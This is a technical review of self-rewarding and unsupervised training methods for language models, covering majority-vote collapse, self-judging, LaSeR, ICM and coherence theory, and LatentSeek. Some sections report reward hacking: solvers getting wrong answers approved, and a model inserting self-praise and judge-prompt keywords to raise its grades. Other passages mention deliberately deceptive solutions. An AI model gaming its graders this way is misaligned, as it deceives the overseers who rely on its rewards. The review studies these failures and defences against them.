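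Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems. The majority answer was wrong at the start for half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model's answers had concentrated on a single answer for between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced that to at most 2%, while adding it afterward had almost no effect.

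Adding the bonus before the division raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate reward model chose among 32 responses, the untrained model was the most accurate, at 60.3%, compared with 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. A bonus that treats all answers alike also cannot correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the answers in the same order of probability.

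### A monitoring procedure

The most useful safeguard is a small labelled set for deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on their other tests. Although the labels affect only when training stops, using them means the method is no longer entirely unsupervised.

1. Before training, set aside 100 to 200 labelled questions for monitoring and a separate set for the final test.
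2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals and measure accuracy on the monitoring set, averaging several responses per question. With one response to each of 170 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost four points.
3. Log the curves in the table below at every step.
4. Stop after two or three consecutive declines in accuracy, or at once if responses become incoherent, and return to the best checkpoint.

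| Curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Self-reward | It rises while labelled accuracy falls, or jumps suddenly |
| Response length | A sharp drop, or growth through repeated text |
| Token entropy | A rapid fall, or a sudden rise as the text becomes random |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden jump |
| Most common final answer across different questions | Its share keeps growing |
| Share of responses with no final answer | It rises |

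A self-reward near 1 is not enough reason to stop training, because the stable 32-question run also reached that level. The length curve also shows when rationales are shrinking, which likelihood rewards can cause.

Several training settings delay collapse. He et al. got the best results with one update per batch of 64 questions. Splitting the batch into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because later updates used rewards computed for an older version of the model. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole training pass with eight or fewer. A temperature of 1.0 worked well for voting and self-certainty, while 1.2 delayed collapse with the other three rewards. A KL penalty delayed collapse under voting by only about 40 steps.

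Changing the labels or the data did more to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took majority labels from the base model once and kept them fixed, which made training stable with about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, a model can't raise its reward by changing the label, but it can still learn wrong ones. They also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how strongly the base model's samples agreed. Training ran for three passes without collapse, and the model performed about as well as with outcome RL on the full set.

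### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. also use collapse as a low-compute test of whether a base model is worth training with outcome RL. They train the model on majority votes with deliberately unstable settings and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. A later collapse predicts a larger gain from outcome RL.

Suppose the correct answer is 15 in the earlier group of eight answers, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 31. The vote wrongly rewards the three 12s and wrongly denies reward to the two 15s, but it correctly denies reward to the other three, so reward accuracy is 3/8. It reaches zero when all eight answers are 12. A value below 1% therefore means that the model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly on almost every question, so this threshold comes far too late to serve as a stopping rule.

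Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The seven tests used about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many, for one pass of outcome RL on each model. Both figures assume every response reaches the length limit. Weak candidates use the fewest tokens because their runs end when they fail.

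He and colleagues report that the test predicted gains on AIME 2024 better than the difference between the base model's pass@256 and pass@1 did. But three models failed by step 22 and four lasted past step 110, so the sample mainly shows that the test separates poor candidates from good ones, and gives little evidence of how well it ranks models within each group. The test also requires reference answers, although they present it as needing none, because reward accuracy, as they define it, compares the votes with the true answers. A user would need labels for at least a sample of the questions, or a substitute such as the share of questions that receive the same answer, which nobody has validated for this purpose.

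Comparing models of different sizes takes extra care. In separate majority-vote runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained longer before collapsing than Qwen3-4B-Base, which He and colleagues attribute to larger models being more sensitive to wrong labels. It is safest to use the test as a first filter among models of similar size, then do a short run of outcome RL on those that pass.

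## Letting the model judge its own answers

A model can also reward itself by rereading its answer and grading it in words. It reasons separately about the grade, so it can mark down an answer it wrote with high confidence, which confidence rewards cannot do. But because the same model writes and grades the answer, it may repeat its mistakes when it checks for them.

### Grading with a written rubric

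Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of grading whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-rewarding then had five steps:

1. Take new requests, written by a separate chat model.
2. Sample four responses to each request.
3. Have the model grade each response out of 5, with a short justification, three times, and average the grades.
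4. Pair the response with the highest grade with the one with the lowest, and skip the request if all the grades are equal.
5. Train on the pairs, and use the new model in the next round.

The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π_ref a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the four averages are 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0, only the first and last responses affect training.

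On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two. Its responses also became more than twice as long, which may explain some of those wins. Human-ranked grading examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-rewarding began, and the two rounds raised it only to 81.7%.

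Mathematics barely benefited from the training. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. On MT-Bench, which scores responses out of 10, scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while those for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their initial data contained too few reasoning problems. The rubric probably contributed too, because it awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but does not explicitly require the judge to check that the answer is correct.

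### Training the judge and grading each step

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model writes 11 judgements of each response. For the response whose grades vary most, it compares the judgements in pairs to decide which follow the rubric best. DPO then trains the model on preferred and rejected examples of both judgements and responses. To discourage padding, the method picks the shortest response graded near the top as the preferred one.

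Four rounds of self-rewarding that also trained the judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. Mathematics performance again improved only slightly.

The judge also became more lenient. When two judgements differed in grade, the model preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones.

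A single grade also does not show where a solution went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge individual steps and trains it on preferences between them. In the earlier robe problem, such a judge could prefer "half of 2 is 1" to "2 bolts of white" before either solution reached a total. The method outperformed the original self-rewarding procedure on several mathematics benchmarks, but its success depended heavily on how capable the model was at the start.

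### Checking answers in Countdown

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5 − 2. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, although many are equivalent. A solver may have to search through many of them, while a checker only has to confirm that each number appears once and that the result is 24. A model that often fails to find a solution can still recognise one, so Countdown has a large generation-verification gap.

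He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Each model checked its own expressions and answered true or false, and this verdict was the reward. This reward made both models more accurate than an entropy-based confidence reward did.

The share of correct verdicts fell at around step 200, as the solver found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted. The share then recovered and settled above one half, while true accuracy kept rising. Nearly half the rewards could still be wrong. Training can tolerate that many errors if they are close to random, as the earlier experiments with flipped rewards showed, but not if they follow a consistent pattern.

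He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers. Those tools stay equally reliable as the solver changes, but when a language model checks Countdown answers, it can make mistakes in applying the rules.

#### Why the wording of the prompt mattered

He and colleagues tried two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%, but the pretrained-only Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one. The prompt that didn't help the base model lists four checks and has the model answer "True" if all of them pass. The prompt that helped also includes instructions not to look for a new expression, and to answer "False" at once if the expression is missing or invalid.

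The likely reason is that a pretrained-only model has had little practice following instructions. Another attempt is a natural continuation of a puzzle and an attempted answer, so the model may start solving the puzzle again instead of checking the answer. He et al. compared only the complete prompts, so it is unclear which added instructions made the difference.

Prompt wording also mattered in an earlier Countdown experiment. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a frozen copy of the model as judge. With three of the four prompts, the solver learned to get wrong answers approved, even though the judge saw only the solver's final answer. The fourth and most explicit prompt prevented this, and the solver improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked its answers.

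The same model also improved at integration after training on problems it had written and judged itself, although its judge wrongly approved and wrongly rejected about 10% of solutions. The training raised its score on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee by 8 percentage points, to 43%. This is weak evidence, because the exam has 20 problems and the gain is fewer than two of them.

### LaSeR reads the verdict from one token

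Writing out a judgement roughly doubles the computation for each response. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, replace it with a single number, computed from the probability that the model gives to one otherwise unused token immediately after its solution:

score = β · (log π(token | question, solution) − c)

Here c is the token's typical log-probability before training, about −23 for Qwen2.5-7B, and β is 0.1. Training pushes the score towards 1 after a correct solution and 0 after a wrong one. A log-probability of −23 gives a score of 0, and −13 gives a score of 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "correct". Even at −13, the token's probability is only about two in a million, so it hardly affects what the model writes.

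The formula comes from the same idealised update as the sharpening theorem, here with e^(1/β) = e^10. This token is so rare that rescaling the probabilities changes almost nothing, so β times the change in its log-probability recovers the reward.

LaSeR still needs reference answers, because it learns its self-scores from a check against them. Outcome RL continues alongside, and the self-score contributes 10% of the advantage. The table averages results over five mathematics benchmarks, or three for OctoThinker. The judging score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 50.

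| | Accuracy, outcome RL (%) | Accuracy, LaSeR (%) | Judging, outcome RL | Judging, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The models trained only with outcome RL judged their own solutions in response to a prompt, and none did much better than chance. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9. Learning to solve problems evidently does not make a model good at judging its own solutions.

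LaSeR improved judging much more than solving. On solutions from the trained Open-Reasoner-Zero model, its judging score of 77.6 was close to the 78.9 of a separate reward model of the same size, which Yang and colleagues trained on 500,000 responses. The scores LaSeR gives to solutions are most useful after training, when there are no reference answers, because they can be used to give likely correct solutions more weight in a vote. Shorter solutions tend to get higher scores. Among responses to one olympiad problem, the rank correlation between score and length was −0.83. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so the scores may partly reflect length.

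### How much judging skill is already there

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that base models can already largely judge their own work, which seems to conflict with the low judging scores before training. But they tested a different ability, predicting the 0-to-9 grades that GPT-5.4 would give open-ended responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measured agreement as (1 − average error / 9)², so perfect predictions score 1.

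With a few examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.63, which corresponds to an average error of nearly two points. GPT-5.4's grade was among the model's five most probable grades 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice of five. Random choice is a weak baseline because, if most grades fall in the middle of the scale, a model can do well by always predicting a typical grade. The untrained model was better at predicting middling grades than very high or low ones, so some of its apparent skill may come from predicting the grades judges usually give.

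Their training method, self-evaluation elicitation (SEE), alternates two phases:

1. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model answers a request and predicts its grades. The reward gives 70% of the weight to GPT-5.4's grades for the answer and 30% to the accuracy of the prediction.
2. In the fine-tuning phase, GPT-5.4's grades replace the predicted ones, and the model trains only on those grade tokens. This improves its predictions without directly training it to write different answers.

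Fifteen rounds of SEE on 160 requests raised the model's agreement with GPT-5.4 to 0.73, with an average error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 requests. SEE also improved agreement with two judges it had not trained on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the model had not just learned GPT-5.4's preferences.

There was more supervision than the figure of 160 suggests, because GPT-5.4 graded new responses to the same requests in every round. Each result also comes from a single training run, and no humans graded the responses. The small number of requests supports the view that SEE brought out a skill the model already partly had, but predicting another model's grade for an essay is a different skill from detecting an error in a proof.

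### How solvers exploit their judges

A judge that shares the solver's misconceptions rewards answers based on them. Suppose the judge approves correct answers 90% of the time, unrelated errors 10% of the time, and one shared mistake 95% of the time. Training first removes the unrelated errors, so accuracy may rise. It then slowly replaces correct answers with the shared mistake, because the judge approves it slightly more often. The judge's average accuracy across all errors could hide this problem.

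The solver can also learn to raise its grades without improving its answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, gives an example from training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model graded each prediction on five qualities. The model in training learned to raise its grades by inserting self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's prompt, neither of which made its predictions more accurate. A model that grades itself could learn to do the same.

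The Qwen team used three defences:

- A program checked some predictions and gave 25 points for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The team combined the judge's grades and these rule-based rewards at a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions separated predictable content, which had to match exactly, from content that could reasonably vary. Praise in a part that required an exact match earned nothing.
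- The judge saw only the prediction, extracted from between tags, and not the model's reasoning.

The rule-based reward is an anchor because wording cannot influence it, but it may not be enough alone, which is why the other two defences matter. If the 9-to-1 ratio is a weighting within each reward, a correct prediction adds 2.5 points from the program, while self-praise that raised the judge's average grade by one point out of five would add 4.5.

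### When a judgement adds information

A written judgement provides information beyond the model's confidence when checking an answer takes a different and easier calculation than finding it, as in Countdown. If the judge solves the problem again and compares answers, its verdict is roughly equivalent to one more vote among the model's sampled answers. If it approves whatever looks familiar, its verdict reflects only the confidence the model already had.

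*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the purest form of the last case, in which the judge's grade equals the response's log-probability. If each round also has a KL penalty of weight β towards the current model, the ideal update raises every response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. Power sampling aims for the same distribution, with α = 2 when β = 1. Guarantees for such a judge are therefore about sharpening, and do not show that written reasoning about an answer helps.

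Judges can also learn from outside information, so some of these methods rely on more than the model itself.

| Method | What the model judges | Outside information about good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding | General quality, out of 5 | Grading examples based on human rankings |
| Countdown self-verification | Whether the expression is correct | The rules of the puzzle, in the prompt |
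| LaSeR | Whether the solution is correct | Reference answers |
| SEE | Grades for five qualities | GPT-5.4's grades |

For questions with short answers, a small labelled set can show whether a judge adds anything to a majority vote. If the judge rejects 70% of wrong majority answers and only 10% of correct ones, it can correct the vote. If it rejects 12% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, it is mostly repeating the vote, and the extra computation would be better used to draw more samples.

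## Training on labels chosen to be consistent with one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset of answers together, unlike the judges in the previous section, which grade one answer at a time. A pretrained-only model labels each answer as true or false, and a search adjusts the labels until each one is easy to predict from the others. Fine-tuning on those labels produces the judge. ICM uses agreement across questions, whereas a majority vote uses agreement among answers to a single question.

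Wen, Ankner and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, developed ICM for questions that people cannot judge reliably (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). If annotators approve convincing errors, a model trained on their labels learns to make them. ICM is meant to avoid this by using what the model has already learned about concepts such as correctness.

### The score and the search

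The first part of ICM's score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)

Here x_i is an example, such as a problem with a proposed solution, and y_i is its label. The other examples and their labels go into the prompt, and the model's next-token probabilities give p. If the labels in the prompt consistently use "True" for correct arithmetic, the model can pick up the pattern and predict the next label confidently.

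Giving every example the same label is also highly predictable, so the full score subtracts contradictions:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts contradictory pairs of labels, each pair twice. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same problem as correct, or if one ranks response A above B and the other ranks B above A. α usually starts at 50.

Suppose the dataset contains only four solutions to the earlier robe problem. Two give the correct answer, 3, one gives 4, and one gives 1. The probabilities below are invented.

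| Labels for 3, 3, 4, 1 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, False, True, False | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | −212.0 | 0 | −212.0 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, False, False, False | 0.8, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | −148.6 | 0 | −148.6 |
| True, True, False, False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | −32.9 | 0 | −32.9 |
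| True, True, True, True | 0.85 each | −32.5 | 10 | −42.5 |

On predictability alone, calling everything true would narrowly win. The penalty for contradictions puts the correct labels first.

A real dataset has far too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
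3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the pair and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and shrinks. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the search has reached the first row of the table, where only the solution answering 4 is marked true. It then picks the first solution answering 3, and the model assigns 0.7 to "True" and 0.3 to "False". Solutions answering 3 and 4 are now both marked true, so step 4 compares three repairs. Marking only the solution answering 3 true scores −148.6, marking only the solution answering 4 true scores −212.0, and marking both false scores −183.3. The search keeps the first repair, which scores highest. When it next visits the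 other solution answering 3, the model assigns 0.9 to "True" and 0.1 to "False", and U rises to −32.9.

Step 5 lets the search escape from poor labellings that no single change improves. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 6% chance after 100 iterations.

### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. On GSM8K, the model judges solutions rather than writing them. On TruthfulQA, it judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true, and on Alpaca, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

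| Test accuracy (%) | Untrained | Benchmark's true labels | One human label per example | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Training on ICM's labels scores within about a point of training on the true labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca it scores higher than training on human labels, but those are a weak baseline because one annotator labeled each training pair, while the test labels came from a vote among four.

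The task that best matches ICM's purpose is one that the model does better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five annotators averaged 60%. Training on ICM's labels gave about 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study hidden ability, not to improve at guessing gender. It suits that aim because the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check answers that the annotators could not.

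#### Training an assistant

The original search needs many examples in one prompt, so Anthropic lists long inputs as one of the method's limits. For conversations, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to relabel the part left out. With this method, a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to supply the reward for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

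A second assistant was trained with a reward model built on production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than human raters, compared the two assistants and scored them about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

The benefit of human labels is clearer in the reward models themselves. When each was trained on 5,000 pairs, the human-supervised model was more accurate on average than the ICM one on RewardBench, a test of reward models. On the two hardest parts of the test, in chat and mathematics, it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. Training with it on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%.

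### How much of the gain needs ICM

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the performance gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many correctly labeled examples. Even when their labels are useless, the examples show the model what the task is. A simple bootstrap, which puts one round's predictions in the next round's prompt and fixes contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. So most of ICM's gain on these benchmarks does not require its search.

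Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked true labels, because its consistency rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires all four to receive the same label, so a model that correctly labels London false must also label the other three correctly.

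When they reran ICM with the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right. The search is also slow, because each step may query the model once for every label assigned so far. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while the bootstrap labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

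The match with true labels may hold only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with true labels rose by about ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to near chance. A likely reason for the difference is that a large set of true labels teaches the model something new, which its own labels cannot do. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at the larger size.

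### Salient concepts and consistent mistakes

ICM can recover only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to tell the examples apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They described the task only as judging which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

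ICM can also settle on a salient concept that is the wrong one. In a dataset of health claims that includes popular myths, "True" could mark either the correct claims or the claims most people believe. Both patterns are easy to predict from examples and break no consistency rule, so ICM may label the claims by popular belief. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models.

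Errors that follow a pattern may influence a model more than random errors do. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the ICM labels worked much better in prompts. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same when using ICM to predict how people in different countries or political parties answer survey questions. At equal accuracy, the coherent labels did about eight points better on two surveys. A model can continue a pattern more easily than noise, which helps when the pattern is close to the truth and hurts when it is not, as with the earlier rewards flipped by a shared rule.

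### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such methods should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ_n log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

If the order of the answers makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models, χ is the log-probability of the whole set. In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It gives 0.175 to each of four other pairs, which combine mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a total probability of 0.35, so each is more likely than mayonnaise at 0.30. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a χ of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

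Without its minus sign, χ is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Maximising coherence therefore means preferring answers with a short description under the pretrained model. This works like a standard guard against overfitting, in which a learner prefers simple explanations. Let L be the description length in bits, and suppose that N randomly chosen questions have known answers. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on all of them by at most

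√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe has a margin of 23 percentage points, and one that takes 10 bits has a margin of 11.

What counts as simple depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. If the model approximates it poorly, the true answers have a long description and the guarantee is weak.

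The theory only partly explains ICM. The bound requires questions with known answers, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture why coherence alone should work. ICM also maximises a different quantity, because it predicts each label from all the others and not just the earlier ones. Suppose mayonnaise on both had a probability of only 0.01 and the other four pairs shared the rest equally. It would now lose on coherence, scoring −6.6 against −2.0 for each of the others. But each mayonnaise answer would still predict the other perfectly, so the pair's mutual predictability would be 0, the highest possible. ICM can thus favour a set of labels that predict one another well even when the model assigns the whole set a low probability.

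Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that mistakes can be consistent with one another by pointing to pretraining. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with much of the other text the model was trained on, which lowers its coherence. This reply is reasonable when that text contradicts the error, but much weaker when most of it repeats the error, which may be the case for many of the questions that people cannot judge.

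In the survey experiments, ICM's results depended heavily on what the model already knew. With Llama-3.1-70B, examples labelled by ICM worked about as well on average as examples with the true survey answers, giving 71.7% and 71.2% accuracy respectively on questions about national opinion. For Nigeria, ICM's examples gave no significant gain over using no examples. When Mahbub and colleagues supplied four true answers to questions where the model was least certain, accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%. Four true answers to randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%. With the smaller OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples did worse than no examples on three of four datasets.

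Qiu and colleagues' own experiments are small. In one, they had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answer GSM8K questions with its other answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, still below the 44.4% that Meta reports for the same model without this procedure.

A second experiment is more relevant to answers that people cannot check. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored the solutions separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. When it scored about five related solutions together, the honest ones raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did. This suggests that a weak model could catch some deception by comparing answers. However, GPT-5 was deceiving on request, and a model trained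 to deceive might keep its answers consistent.

### Stress tests

Standard benchmarks lack some difficulties that unsupervised methods may face in real use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three such difficulties. They used the bootstrap instead of ICM because it is much faster, and they also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input.

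The first difficulty is that the labels can reflect a more salient feature instead of truth. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over ten points of accuracy on GSM8K. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

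The second is imbalance, because someone who looks for malicious computer commands will mostly have safe ones to learn from. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

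The third is a question with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with statements of political values, to which a good method should assign low confidence. The methods assigned about as much confidence to these as to the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, reports that the bootstrap marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

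Combining several probes, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably. None of these tests used ICM, whose search might behave differently. But ICM also follows whatever pattern the model continues most easily, which is the bootstrap's main weakness.

The researchers could see these failures only because they had the true labels. Where nobody can check the answers, a judge that has learned political leaning or a professor's opinion would still produce confident and consistent labels. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in use. A developer who wants such a judge to find attacks that reviewers would miss could first hide known attacks among a realistic number of safe commands and count how many the judge finds.

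## Drawing out reasoning through the model's hidden states

The probes in the previous section use a model's hidden states to evaluate an answer. Researchers can also modify those states, which changes the model's output without changing its weights.

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds at one token position between two layers. Each layer updates it using the hidden states at that position and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the hidden state by that token's stored vector.

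Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has two tokens, "So" with the vector (1, 0) and "Wait" with (0, 1). The tokens' scores are 2 and 1, which gives "So" a probability of 0.73. Adding (−1, 1) to the hidden state changes it to (1, 2), which gives "Wait" a probability of 0.73 instead. The token vectors, which are part of the weights, don't change.

Changing the hidden state after the last layer affects only the next token, and affects later text only through that token. If the change is made in a middle layer, it also affects later tokens directly, because attention at later positions uses the altered state.

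### LatentSeek

LatentSeek, the method introduced in *Seek in the Dark*, adjusts hidden states separately for each question:

1. The model answers with a step-by-step prompt, and the program stores the last-layer hidden state h_t behind each token x_t.
2. The model grades its response with four true-or-false checks, on the final answer, its understanding of the problem, the calculations and completeness. The program turns the results into a reward R between −1 and 0.
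3. The program keeps the hidden states for the start of the response, usually the first 10–20% of tokens, and changes each one by η · R · ∇ log π(x_t | h_t), where η is the step size.
4. The program converts the changed states into tokens, and the model writes the rest of the response as usual and grades it again.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward passes a threshold, or at most ten times.

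Because R is never positive, an update can only push the model away from the words it has just written. In the two-token example, with R = −1 and η = 1, the first update moves the hidden state from (2, 1) to (1.73, 1.27), and the second moves it to (1.34, 1.66), where "Wait" becomes more likely than "So". The reward affects the size of each push but doesn't show which other word would be better. It probably helps mainly by stopping the search once the model accepts its own answer.

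In a control that fits this reading, a constant reward of −1 gave an average accuracy of 63.0% on GSM8K, compared with 77.2% with the self-reward and 61.6% with no changes. But a constant reward also removes the stopping rule, so this test cannot show that the self-reward guides the updates themselves.

#### Gains over step-by-step prompting

The table averages results for five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt required the final answer either in a box or in JSON, a structured text format. "Best of 3" keeps the response the model grades highest out of three.

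| Accuracy (%) | Step-by-step prompt | Majority vote of 3 | Best of 3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

LatentSeek scores 10 to 16 points higher than the step-by-step prompt on GSM8K and 4 to 5 points higher on MATH-500. On AIME, it solves about two more problems out of 30.

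Best of 3 is the fairest comparison because it uses the same grading and a similar number of tokens. LatentSeek's 15-point lead over it on GSM8K with JSON depends heavily on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scores 68% with a boxed answer but 15% with JSON. Without that model, and compared with the best of ten responses instead of three, LatentSeek leads by about four points.

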